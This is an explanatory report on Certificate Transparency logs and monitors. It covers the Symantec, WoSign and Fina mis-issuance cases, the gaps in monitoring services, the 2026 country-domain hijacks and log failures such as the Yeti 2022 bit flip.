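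Google forbids other software to use the list in this way, and the apps had become a problem for Chrome too, since a change that Chrome needed might break a bank's app. Google could not simply take the list offline, because apps had broken when it tried that with an older version. In January 2026, DeBlasio (2026) announced in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* that the apps would receive a separate, frozen copy. Google recognises the apps by how they identify themselves when requesting the list, and by April it was serving the frozen copy to most of them.

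A frozen list gradually becomes useless, because each log on it eventually closes. According to Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists*, the list's logs will not be able to supply enough SCTs for any certificate that expires on or after 1 July 2027. Google therefore added two "mimic" logs, an idea from Rob Stradling of the CA Sectigo. A mimic stores no certificates and is only a pair of keys. Google has published the private keys, so anyone can sign an SCT that the apps will accept. The apps continue to work, but Google warns that any certificate can now pass their check without being in a log.

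Sectigo offered to put mimic SCTs into certificates for customers who asked, while Google Trust Services declined because it had higher priorities. To get the attention of developers it could not contact, Google planned to break the apps deliberately between July and November 2026, for up to four hours at a time and at most once every two weeks. During these periods the frozen list would contain only the mimics. Google advises developers to remove the library and use Android's own check on version 16 or later. On older versions it advises them not to check SCTs at all, because the outside libraries have not kept up with changes to the logs.

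## How Symantec and WoSign were caught and sanctioned

Between 2016 and 2018, browser makers withdrew trust from Symantec, one of the world's largest CAs, and from WoSign, a Chinese CA. Symantec had let its staff and partners issue certificates without proper checks. WoSign had put false dates in certificates and concealed its purchase of StartCom, an Israeli CA. Outsiders found much of the evidence in the public logs, but some of the worst failures were not visible there.

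### A test certificate for google.com

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not ordered. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the logs. It came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day. Google had no reason to think that users had been at risk, but blocked the precertificate's key in Chrome.

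The precertificate was in the logs because it was for an Extended Validation certificate, the only kind that Chrome then required CAs to log. Only Google could tell that it was wrong, because to anyone else it would have looked like an ordinary certificate from a well-known CA.

Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates, issued without the owners' knowledge, for domains of five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google found several more by searching the logs for a few minutes, and on 6 October it sent them to the other companies that maintain lists of trusted CAs. Symantec carried out another audit and on 12 October announced a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Anyone could have recognised that last group by looking up the names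 in public domain registers.

Symantec blamed individuals who had violated its policies, and it dismissed three employees. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, which lists the company's failings and its replies, concludes from the number of test certificates that issuing them was common practice, and dates them back to April 2009. Industry rules had allowed test certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014, but Symantec kept issuing them after the rules changed. The company also said that no test certificate had left its network. Mozilla could not see how that was true, since some were in the logs.

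Google continued to trust Symantec at this point but ordered it to log all its certificates from June 2016, to explain why its own audit had missed the ones Google found, and to undergo an outside security audit.

### Certificates for "test, Korea"

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the log monitor who later traced the unusable certificates of 2025, reported finding four certificates for example.com that Symantec had issued in July 2016, six weeks after the new logging rule took effect. ICANN, which owns example.com, told him it had not authorised them. Kathleen Wilson reproduced his message in *Symantec*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker.

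He did not ask the owners of the other domains, many of whom were squatters, and argued from the entries themselves:

- Some certificates gave "1" as the region and city, and "1" or "12" as the name of the organisation.
- Two certificates each covered the same 11 domains, from test.com to test11.com. Most of those domains belonged to different owners with no apparent connection.
- One certificate also covered the domain of CrossCert, a Korean company, whose name appeared in three of the example.com certificates.
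- Many others named an organisation called "test" in "test, Korea".

Censys, a service that scans the internet, had never seen the certificates for the "test" domains in use.

A week later, Symantec (2017) traced 127 certificates to CrossCert. CrossCert was one of four partners, called registration authorities, that checked customers for Symantec and could issue certificates under its name. Symantec's system had flagged orders containing the word "test", but CrossCert's managers had overridden the warnings without consulting Symantec. Of the 127 certificates, 94 came from a new CrossCert service that gave customers trial certificates. The oldest dated from January 2010 and the newest from the day before Ayer's message.

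CrossCert had passed its most recent published audit, which covered the period to June 2016. Mozilla's investigation found that CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money and that Symantec had not noticed. Symantec also had no process for reviewing the warnings that its partners overrode.

The method was easy to copy. Eight days after Ayer's message, DigiCert's Jeremy Rowley (2017) reported in *Test Certificates* that the company had run a similar search and found improperly issued Verizon test certificates.

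### 127 certificates or 30,000

In March 2017, Google's Chrome team said that the number of affected certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years, according to ma.ttias.be's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading and insisted that the figure was 127.

The two companies were counting different things. *Questions for Symantec*, an online exchange about the affair, lists 10,603, 4,430, 13,521 and 2,935 active certificates for the four partners, or 31,489 in total. Nobody showed that all of these had gone to the wrong people. The argument for the larger number is that a certificate is unreliable if nobody can confirm that the required checks took place.

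Mozilla's findings support that argument for at least some of the partners. The people issuing certificates at Certsuperior were inadequately trained, and the company had used an unlicensed auditor. Certisur had no audit against the Baseline Requirements. CrossCert's records of its telephone checks were incomplete, so nobody could confirm that it had done them properly. Symantec shut down the partner programme and promised to recheck CrossCert's certificates. It relied on the other partners' own records to decide which of their certificates needed rechecking, and Mozilla warned that those records might be unreliable too.

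A log could not have settled the dispute, because a certificate doesn't record whether or how the CA checked the customer.

### Three years to remove Symantec

Distrusting Symantec's certificates all at once would have broken many websites. Google first proposed to shorten the lifetime that Chrome would accept for Symantec's existing certificates, starting with 33 months in Chrome 59 and 27 months in Chrome 60. After a long public debate, it settled at the end of July on a different plan, described in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Other organisations would operate new infrastructure for Symantec's customers while Symantec rebuilt its own, and Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's old infrastructure.

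Mozilla had to decide whether to move faster. Gervase Markham (2017), who led its investigation, told Mozilla's policy forum that an earlier date would mean taking the lead on the risk of breaking websites, and that Mozilla would otherwise accept Google's. The resulting plan for Firefox had four steps:

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Other organisations begin issuing certificates for Symantec |
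| January 2018 | Firefox shows web developers a warning about Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
| May 2018 | Firefox rejects those certificates |
| October 2018 | Firefox stops trusting Symantec's root certificates, with some exceptions |

Firefox would first reject the certificates Symantec had issued before it had to log every certificate. The last step was due just over three years after the google.com precertificate.

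### The GitHub certificate that nobody found in a log

The WoSign case began with a typing mistake. In *The story of how WoSign gave me an SSL certificate for GitHub.com*, Stephen Schrauger recounts that in June 2015 he ordered a free certificate for med.ucf.edu, a University of Central Florida site he managed. He accidentally added www.ucf.edu, the university's main site, which he did not control, and WoSign approved it.

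He then tried GitHub, a site that stores programmers' code and gave each user a web address under its own domain. He proved that he controlled schrauger.github.com and received a certificate that also covered github.com itself. With it he could have impersonated GitHub to anyone whose connection he controlled.

WoSign's staff noticed the next day, because "github" was on their list of sensitive names. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* says they revoked the GitHub certificates but did not look for others like them. WoSign fixed the flaw two months later in an unrelated update and did not tell Mozilla. WoSign's next audit did not mention the matter.

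Schrauger feared that WoSign would keep the flaw quiet, so he asked a well-known security researcher to pass on a warning, but it never arrived. A year later he found that WoSign had never revoked the university certificate. He also found that Chrome still accepted his revoked GitHub certificate, because it checked only a short built-in list of revoked certificates. He told GitHub, which told Google on 17 August 2016.

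GitHub would probably have found nothing in the logs in June 2015, because WoSign did not commit to logging all its certificates until July 2016 and Schrauger had used his certificate only on his own computer. *Incidents involving the CA WoSign* (Markham, 2016) opened a discussion a week after GitHub's tip. In it, WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, thanked another participant for "posting to CT", which suggests that somebody outside WoSign had submitted the certificate.

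WoSign eventually listed 33 certificates that it had issued because of this flaw and a related one. Another flaw, in early 2015, let applicants prove that they controlled a website through any port (a numbered channel on a server), including the high-numbered ports that ordinary users of a shared server can open. WoSign listed 72 certificates issued in this way. A participant in the discussion then said that his own certificate was missing from the list, and Wang admitted that WoSign had never recorded which port each applicant used.

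### Sixty-two certificates from one Sunday

WoSign's false dates left a trace in the logs. The hash function SHA-1 was no longer secure, so industry rules forbade CAs to issue certificates that used it from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date in each certificate, but the CA sets that date and can choose an earlier one. Some customers still wanted SHA-1 certificates for old equipment. Worldpay, a payment company, had to ask browser makers publicly for their consent before Symantec could issue it eight SHA-1 certificates.

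Mozilla set out its evidence in *WoSign and StartCom*, which drew on research by Thijs Alkemade of the security company Computest. One type of WoSign's SHA-1 certificates almost always carried a start time in Chinese working hours, with a gap for lunch, so employees were evidently approving them by hand. But WoSign had dated 62 of them to Sunday 20 December 2015, with times spread across all 24 hours.

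This pattern was suspicious but did not prove anything. There was proof for six of the 62, because they were Extended Validation certificates and therefore contained SCTs. SCTs go into a certificate before the CA signs it, so WoSign cannot have signed these six before the times in their SCTs. The logs dated three of the SCTs 31 December and the others 4, 5 and 18 January, which was 10 to 28 days after the dates on the certificates. Among the 898 Extended Validation certificates with SCTs that WoSign ever issued, no other gap exceeded 51 hours.

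Mozilla relied on circumstantial evidence for the other 56. Many had a counterpart for the same domain that used the newer SHA-256 and had a start date in 2016, which suggested that WoSign had issued both together. A security researcher had obtained two of the 62 while experimenting with StartCom's automatic service in July 2016. When he changed one value in a request, the service issued WoSign certificates dated 20 December 2015.

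WoSign conceded that it had mis-issued the researcher's two certificates and the six with SCTs, and it attributed the six to delays and a software bug. It insisted that it had properly issued the rest in 2015. PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, reported that WoSign later admitted to backdating 64 certificates.

### The concealed purchase of StartCom

Company records in Israel showed that WoSign had acquired all of StartCom on 1 November 2015, through intermediary companies in Britain and Hong Kong. Mozilla had a Hebrew-speaking lawyer confirm this. Mozilla's rules allow one CA to buy another but require the buyer to disclose the purchase. WoSign had denied the change of ownership, and later described it as an equity investment in a business that it ran separately.

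The certificates contradicted the claim that StartCom operated separately from WoSign. After a four-day shutdown in December 2015, the serial numbers on StartCom's certificates always began with a digit from 1 to 6, as WoSign's did. The weekly dip in StartCom's output also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. During the shutdown, StartCom had issued three certificates for Richard Wang's personal blog. StartCom was therefore probably using WoSign's systems, though this evidence did not reveal who owned the company.

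Mozilla then linked the purchase to the false dates. Tyro, an Australian payment company, had always bought its certificates from other CAs. Its last SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016. The next day a new one from StartCom appeared in the logs, dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for the upgrade. If the date was real, Tyro had chosen an unfamiliar CA six months early, while that CA's website was closed, and then left the certificate unused until the old one expired. Mozilla concluded that StartCom had backdated the certificate to spare Tyro the public process.

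### Eleven weeks to sanction WoSign

Mozilla decided to reject new certificates from both companies. It proposed a ban of at least a year, after which they could reapply if they passed an audit of their software and logged every certificate. It would also stop accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of the problems. WoSign had offered to issue certificates only for the Chinese market, but Mozilla replied that its users in China deserved the same protection as everyone else.

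Mozilla planned to use the dates WoSign wrote in its certificates to decide which ones were new, and threatened to remove both companies immediately and permanently if they backdated any more. Matt Palmer, a participant in the public discussion, had suggested using the earliest SCT instead, as Chrome now does for its cut-off dates, because WoSign's dates were worthless.

*Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) announced Google's decision on 31 October, less than eleven weeks after GitHub's tip. Google found that WoSign had knowingly issued improper certificates to get around browser restrictions, and that managers at both companies had tried to mislead the browser makers. From version 56, Chrome would reject certificates that either company issued after 21 October. Older certificates would keep working for a time if they had been logged or belonged to known customers.

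### Later decisions

Most later cases concerned poor compliance rather than fraud. In April 2019 Ayer noticed 14 precertificates from the French CA Certinomis for an unregistered domain and reported them to Mozilla. *Certificate Authority Certinomis removed from Firefox browser* (Böck, 2019) reports that Ryan Sleevi of Google raised concerns about Certinomis's response, and that Mozilla compiled a list of the company's earlier violations. Mozilla removed Certinomis from Firefox within about two months of Ayer's discovery.

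In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, a large North American CA. In May 2025 it announced the same for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google cited repeated breaches of the rules, unkept promises to improve, and too little progress after the companies' public incident reports, but it did not accuse any of the three of forging or backdating certificates. Firmaprofesional's cut-off in 2026 also followed a breach of Chrome's rules.

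Of these CAs, only WoSign and StartCom, which were under the same ownership, lost trust for deliberate deception. Symantec is harder to classify because its partner knowingly overrode warnings, but browser makers faulted Symantec for inadequate supervision.

### Logs or root programs

The main findings of 2015 to 2017 only partly bear out the claim in Chromium's documentation that the logs exposed problems at many CAs.

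| Finding | Who noticed first | Time from issue to public exposure | Decisive evidence from outside the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| google.com precertificate | Google, in the logs | 4 days | Google's knowledge that it had ordered nothing |
| CrossCert's certificates | Ayer, in the logs | 1 day to 7 years | ICANN's reply and Symantec's records of overridden warnings |
| GitHub certificate | WoSign's staff | 14 months | Schrauger's own account |
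| WoSign's false dates | Outside researchers, partly in the logs | About 8 months | None for the six certificates with SCTs |
| Purchase of StartCom | Outsiders | About 10 months | Company records |

The logs mattered most when a CA's account of its own actions was wrong. In 2011 investigators had depended on DigiNotar's own records, which the intruder had altered. Using the logs, Google could show within minutes that Symantec's count was too low, and WoSign could not dispute a date someone else had signed.

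Many other failures came to light by other means. Mozilla listed 15 issues with Symantec, not counting two it struck out. Symantec itself reported three of them, and its audits revealed several others. An outsider pointed out that Symantec had, in effect, made browsers trust certificates from a complicated US government system whose issuers were not all audited.

The example.com certificates had been public in the logs for months before Ayer wrote about them, so logging alone did not prompt anyone to act. In 2015 Google ordered Symantec to log its ordinary certificates as a penalty, and that logging helped produce the evidence for Google's next penalty.

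The browser makers did not always act on evidence they already had. Symantec's audits for 2015 disclosed that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that the company had failed to review its system logs. Mozilla received those reports and raised no objection at the time.

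## Who reads the certificate logs, and the 1.1.1.1 certificates that went unnoticed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without asking Cloudflare, the company that uses it. Fina submitted them to the public logs, where anyone could have found them. Cloudflare runs logs itself and emails customers about new certificates for their domains, yet it learned of Fina's certificates from outsiders in September 2025.

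### Twelve certificates for one address

Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, at 1.1.1.1, is a service that looks up the network address for a website's name. Devices contact the resolver by its address because they cannot look up a name before they have a resolver, so its certificate has to include that address as well as Cloudflare's domain names. An attacker with a forged certificate who could also intercept a victim's connection could see which sites the victim looked up and reply with false addresses. About 60% of queries to 1.1.1.1 are unencrypted and involve no certificate, so the forgery threatened only the encrypted queries.

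According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour, four of them within five minutes. The other seven stayed valid for between 9 and 102 days. Fina said its staff had made an error entering the addresses while testing the issuing system, and it gave a similar account in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. It seemed to regard the certificates' appearance in the logs as part of the error. Cloudflare replied that publishing test certificates was correct, and that the error was signing a certificate with live keys for an address Fina did not control.

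The first public sign was a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and its staff misjudged both. On 3 September Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told Mozilla's public policy forum about three of the certificates, which were still valid. Cloudflare answered 34 minutes later, by its own timeline. By then the first of the twelve certificates was more than 18 months old.

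Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It checked past routing announcements for 1.1.1.1 and saw no sign that anyone had diverted its traffic, but it could not have detected an attacker on a victim's own network. Fina said that the private keys had never left its systems and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify either claim.

### Why Windows trusted Fina and Chrome did not

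Fina was on Microsoft's list of trusted CAs, and an EU trust service also recognised it, but it was not on the default lists of Chrome, Android, Apple or Mozilla. Ben Wilson of Mozilla told Zhang that Fina had never been in Mozilla's root program. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared the lists and found that Microsoft's was the longest. In 2018 Windows had 371 root certificates, Apple's macOS 168 and Mozilla 148.

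The browser makers that enforce logging therefore had no authority over Fina. Chrome's rule of June 2026 would not have bound it either, since it covers only the CAs that Chrome trusts. Most programs that look up DNS names do not check for SCTs, so those on Windows would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". It advised every root program to require logging and said it was working to add SCT checks to DNS software. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

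### Why Cloudflare missed them

Cloudflare blamed three failures of its own. Its alert system ignored certificates for IP addresses. Its filters were too weak for the number of certificates it manages, so its staff could not keep up with the alerts by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains. A month before the discovery, Cloudflare (2025) had announced public statistics on the certificates in the logs, with a filter for those that contain IP addresses, the kind its alerts ignored.

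A reader of the logs could have found these entries suspicious without knowing much about Cloudflare. The certificates also covered names such as test11.hr and test12.hr, most of them unregistered, and one listed its owner as "TEST D.D.". They resembled the "test, Korea" certificates that Ayer had reported in 2017.

Within a day of Zhang drawing attention to Fina, other forum readers had found more improper certificates. One reported a certificate for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle. Another ran a single query on the search service Censys and found certificates for private network addresses, names with no domain ending, and names containing spaces. Public CAs may not certify any of these. He said it would take a while to list all of Fina's mistakes.

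### How a monitor works

Most domain owners who watch the logs at all use a monitoring company's service, which works in four steps:

1. The service downloads the new entries from every log it follows.
2. It extracts the names in each certificate and merges duplicates. A certificate usually appears in several logs, often both as a precertificate and as the final version.
3. It files the certificate in an index under those names.
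4. It answers searches, or compares the names with its customers' domains and sends an alert when they match.

Matching a search to all the relevant certificates is difficult. The owner of shop.example.com needs to see certificates for that exact name, for any name beneath it, and for the wildcard *.example.com, which also covers it. Li and colleagues found that the five services they studied handled these cases differently, and that three needed an extra search to show the wildcard. Three of the five also searched only domain names and not the IP address field, where Fina had put 1.1.1.1.

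An alert shows only that a certificate exists, and the domain owner has to decide whether it is legitimate. Cloudflare's help page *Certificate Transparency Monitoring* tells customers to check whether they own the domain, whether they or a supplier ordered the certificate, and whether its names and dates look reasonable. If not, they should ask the CA to revoke it. Cloudflare's alerts are off by default.

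### What it costs to read everything

In October 2018, Li and colleagues counted 2.87 billion entries in 88 public logs. Since June, the 50 logs that mattered to browsers had been growing by 7.8 million entries, or about 44 gigabytes, a day. Following them took a permanent connection of 5 megabits per second, and storing everything took 15 terabytes. The researchers concluded that this was beyond most domain owners. An owner who only wants to find certificates for one domain needs less storage, because they can discard every other entry after reading it. They still need a program that runs without interruption, keeps up with the logs and copes with malformed certificates.

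The French search service ctlogs.dev claims 127.4 billion entries from 84 active logs and 115 closed ones on its website, *Certificate Transparency Search*. That is about 44 times the 2018 count. At the average entry size that Li and colleagues measured, those entries would fill about 700 terabytes. The service counts 30.1 billion certificates among them, so a monitor reads roughly four entries for each certificate.

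Much of the volume is duplicate certificates. In August 2026, somebody known for copying certificates from log to log began submitting them to a log whose operators include Filippo Valsorda. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that submissions rose from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. At 100 a second, one log would receive more than eight million submissions a day.

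Shorter certificate lifetimes will add more log entries. Under the 47-day limit of 2029, a site will need about eight certificates a year. During the move to quantum-resistant signatures, a site may temporarily need up to four certificates at once (Ristić, 2026, *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*). Newer logs publish their entries as plain files, which makes each entry easier to download, but monitors still have to process all of them.

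### Who pays for it

Several of the monitoring services are free to domain owners because a company runs them alongside another business. Sectigo, a CA, maintains crt.sh, a free search site that Cloudflare's own staff relied on during the Fina incident. Cloudflare includes its alerts in every plan at no extra cost. DigiCert also offers monitoring. An owner who depends on a CA's monitor to report that CA's own mistakes is trusting it both to issue certificates correctly and to disclose when it hasn't.

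Free services can also shut down. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) listed 12 monitoring services, two of which had closed, including Google's public search page.

Other services sell access. ctlogs.dev provides a free key for testing and non-commercial use and charges businesses, which may build the data into their own products. Its list of uses starts with mapping an organisation's internet-facing computers and using old records in penetration tests and investigations, and ends with detecting certificates that nobody requested. The earlier uses give security companies a steady reason to pay. A small domain owner gains little from subscribing in an ordinary year, because forged certificates are rare and most alerts are about renewals.

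So nobody pays for a general inspection of other people's certificates. Ayer did not own example.com, and noticing Fina's odd names was left to any outsider who happened to look.

### Alerts that owners stop reading

In 2026, Yang and Nakarikanti announced a redesign of Cloudflare's certificate alerts in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*. The alerts were then on for more than 650,000 customer domains, but that number is a poor guide to how many people read the emails, because it counts domains that somebody had once signed up. One customer, "tired of regularly getting spammed" with alerts about normal renewals, had disabled them on all their sites and admitted that they had stopped reading them.

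Cloudflare had caused much of the noise, because it orders certificates for its customers and then warned them about each one. A free certificate can renew up to six times a year. The systems for ordering certificates and reading the logs did not share information, so the log-reading system could not distinguish expected certificates from unexpected ones.

The engineers first considered a fingerprint of the certificate's contents, which is the same for the precertificate and the final version. It arrived too late. The ordering system receives only the final certificate, and by then the precertificate has appeared in the logs and triggered an alert. They settled on the public key, which exists before the CA sees the order:

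1. Cloudflare generates a new pair of keys for each certificate and records a hash of the public key.
2. The CA logs the precertificate and later the final certificate, both of which contain that key.
3. The alert system reads an entry, hashes the key in it and looks for the hash in Cloudflare's records.
4. If the hash is there, the system stays silent. Otherwise it emails the customer.

An outsider cannot get a usable certificate past this check by copying a public key from an old one, because using the certificate requires the matching private key, which Cloudflare holds. The check assumes that Cloudflare's ordering system works properly. If someone tricked that system into ordering a certificate for another person's domain, the key would be in the records and the check as described would suppress the alert.

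The filter covers only certificates that Cloudflare orders. A customer who also buys certificates elsewhere still receives alerts for those and has to remember which are genuine. In a large company, the person who reads the alert may not know what another department has bought. A monitor is much more useful when it has a reliable list of the certificates the owner authorised, but few owners keep one.

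### How many certificates the search services miss

A second weakness is that the monitor may not find the certificate at all. Li and colleagues tested this on 27 October 2018 by searching five services for the unexpired certificates of 6,000 websites, the 1,000 most popular and 5,000 drawn at random from the top million. No service gave complete results for every site. For the popular sites, the missing share ranged from 12.6% at Censys to 52.3% at Google's service.

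The researchers had no complete list of certificates, so they used the combined results of all five services as their reference. This count leaves out any certificate that every service missed, so the true shares of missed certificates could be higher. In a separate test, they obtained 102 certificates for their own domains. Four services returned all of them within eight hours of logging, while Facebook's was still missing 21 about four weeks after the researchers ordered the first batch.

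Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise over 52 days in early 2020, with six services and nearly 4,000 domains. They found 964,050 distinct certificates. Their headline result is that the services missed between 8.4% and 65.7%, but this includes certificates that a service returned late. The number that a service never returned is often much smaller:

| Service | Missing from results at least once | Never returned |
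|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | None |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | None |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

Large domains account for many of the gaps. Entrust returned at most 5,000 results per search, which explains 466,828 missing certificates from only 22 domains. Facebook's service lost results when it split them across pages. Most of SSLMate's missing certificates came from errors on two days, when it failed to answer searches for two very large domains, and it reported those errors openly. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of the risk to a small site with a dozen certificates.

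All five monitors showed some certificates late. Nearly all of the late certificates had appeared within two days at Google and SSLMate, six days at crt.sh and 15 days at Censys, but some took 51 days at Entrust. Logs usually publish an entry within minutes, so most of the time between a forgery and its discovery depends on the monitor. A 51-day delay is longer than the 2011 interception of Google's users in Iran, which lasted less than four weeks.

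Some of the faults would have let an attacker hide a certificate from a service. Browsers ignore capitalization in domain names, but Entrust's search did not, so a forged certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would work in a browser but not appear in the results for www.facebook.com. Sun and colleagues found 1,428 real certificates with mixed capitals, and Entrust's search missed all of them.

The researchers reported the faults to the services, and the measurements are more than six years old, so the percentages may no longer hold. The type of fault has persisted. In 2025, Cloudflare's monitor also received the log entry but did not recognise the IP address it named.

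### Who checks the monitor

Certificate Transparency has no procedure for checking monitors. Domain owners who read the logs have no motive to deceive themselves, but a hired monitor could miss a forged certificate by accident or conceal it on purpose. Either way, the owner would get no alert, just as when there is nothing to report.

Sun and colleagues propose "watchers", programs that send the same search to several monitors and compare the answers. This catches faults as long as at least one monitor returns the right answer, and it found the 14 probable faults in their trial. The method requires no change to the logs, but it depends on several competing monitors staying in operation and allowing automated searches.

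*Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) proposes extending the log so that a monitor's notifications come with evidence that domain owners can use to verify them. The design requires log operators to do more work.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers the case where an owner discovers a forged certificate in use and the hired monitor had raised no alarm. In a variant of the system that adds receipts, the owner can establish whether the monitor failed and, separately, whether the CA was at fault. The receipts also allow spot checks of a monitor, or let several monitors check one another. A paid monitor has a reason to be careful if somebody could prove its failure, but this does not help users whose traffic an attacker has already read.

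### Certificates from hijacked country domains

In September 2026, attackers took control of the organisations that run the country domains .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). They changed the DNS records of selected sites and then ordered certificates. A CA checks an applicant's control of a domain through the DNS, so the attackers passed the check. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (2026) reports that Google saw no reason to blame the CAs.

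Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks* lists 12 certificates for Google and YouTube names, 11 from Let's Encrypt and one from ZeroSSL. The first dated from 22 September, and the CAs had revoked all 12 by 1 October. Google learned of the hijacks in the week after the last certificates appeared, by which time the earliest had been public for nearly a week. It then searched the logs and found certificates for other companies, including several global brands. It blocked those in Chrome too, and warned the owners where it could.

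Google did not publish a total, but the news site iTnews estimated one by comparing the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates. It counted 32, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. Most of the certificates from each hijack had been issued within about 90 minutes. Nobody has independently reproduced the count, and Google says it may have missed some domains.

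Nothing in these certificates looked wrong, so only the domains' owners could tell that they were unauthorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* reports that Google concluded owners should monitor every domain they hold, including regional ones and "parked" ones that they have registered but do not use. A busy company is most likely to leave out these domains, as Cloudflare left out some of its own.

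Google also recommended a CAA record, a DNS setting that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for a domain and the customer accounts allowed to request them. An attacker who controls the DNS can remove the record, but restoring it after the hijack still helps. CAs may rely on an earlier check of a domain for some time, so without the record an attacker could use a check passed during the hijack to order more certificates.

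### Readers who are looking for targets

Attackers can use the logs to find targets without knowing which certificates are genuine, because every entry names at least one computer that somebody considered worth securing. ctlogs.dev lists every host name that has ever had a certificate under a given domain, with the dates on which each first and last appeared. It counts 6.8 billion names in total, some from machines that left the DNS years ago. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, use lists like this to choose where to begin, and a criminal can make the same search. The site also provides instructions that AI agents can read.

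The names in logged certificates can reveal more than their owners may intend. One of the Fina certificates that the forum's readers found covered the names "finadok" and "spoint2013". The second looks like a server running Microsoft's SharePoint 2013, so an intruder could learn both the product and its age from the name. Other certificates included the IP addresses of machines on a private network. Report URI, which sells monitoring, lists "an internal name made public" among the things its alerts show to customers. By then the name is in a permanent record, and the customer can only rename the machine or protect it better.

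The precertificate also goes into the logs before the final certificate is issued, so a stranger can learn a new server's name before its administrator has installed the certificate, and perhaps before the administrator has set a password. Keeping an unfinished site's address secret offers no protection once the site has its own public certificate.

The same list helps defenders. A company can use it to find its own forgotten servers, old systems that still renew their certificates automatically, and domains that imitate its name in preparation for fraud. But the attacker has the easier task, because an intruder needs only one neglected server, while the company has to find all of them and know which ones it still needs.

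### Hidden names and wildcards

Some CAs and their customers wanted to publish certificates without the sensitive part of the name, so redacted entries replace that part with a question mark. Sun and colleagues found two of these, for "?.delta.com" and "?.?.salesforce.com". Facebook's and Google's services returned neither because they had not indexed such names correctly.

Even with a better index, the owner of delta.com could see only that a certificate existed for something under the domain, and would have to ask the CA what it covered. If a company gives customers their own names under its domain, as GitHub does, no customer could tell whether a redacted certificate was for their site. A forged certificate could therefore go unnoticed among the redacted entries, which was why Chromium's developers rejected redaction.

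That leaves wildcards. An owner with a certificate for *.example.com can add payroll.example.com or test.example.com without ordering new certificates or publishing the names.

This convenience weakens security. If several servers share a wildcard certificate and its key, an intruder who steals the key from the weakest server can impersonate all the others. Wildcards also make forged certificates harder for a monitor to spot. An unexpected certificate for payroll.example.com stands out if the company has no such machine, whereas a forged wildcard differs from the company's real one only in details such as the issuer, date and key. The attackers of September 2026 obtained wildcard certificates for some of their targets.

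Certificate logs for the public web have to list domain names in readable form so that the owners can look for them. Messaging services could not publish their users' phone numbers this way, so they use logs that hide the identifiers used to look up entries.

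## Certificate logs that failed, and the tiled logs that replaced them

A monitor can find a forged certificate only if the logs work, and many logs have broken down. Most failures came from overloaded databases and operators' mistakes, and at most one is known to have been caused by an attack. Since 2025 some operators have switched to tiled logs, which publish their contents as fixed files that any web server can deliver. These logs cost less to run and avoid the most common fault of the older design.

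### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitoring program, Cert Spotter, raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. The program had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed their root hash, which did not match the one in the checkpoint DigiCert had signed for that size. Ayer reported the mismatch to the mailing list where browser makers and log operators discuss such problems. Google's monitoring had also found it.

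*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) describes how Ayer traced the error to entry 65,562,066, whose certificate hash was not in the tree. DigiCert said the entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the checkpoint. Ayer tested this by computing the correct hash and flipping each of its bits in turn. When he flipped the lowest bit of the first byte, the result was in the tree and produced the signed root hash.

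DigiCert could not change the certificate to fit the wrong hash without breaking the hash function. Correcting the hash would have changed the root, and DigiCert had already signed the wrong root for that size. A second checkpoint for the same size would have looked like an attempt to rewrite the log. The error therefore had to stay, and it would have disrupted every check that covered the entry. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. A hardware error or a cosmic ray can flip a bit.

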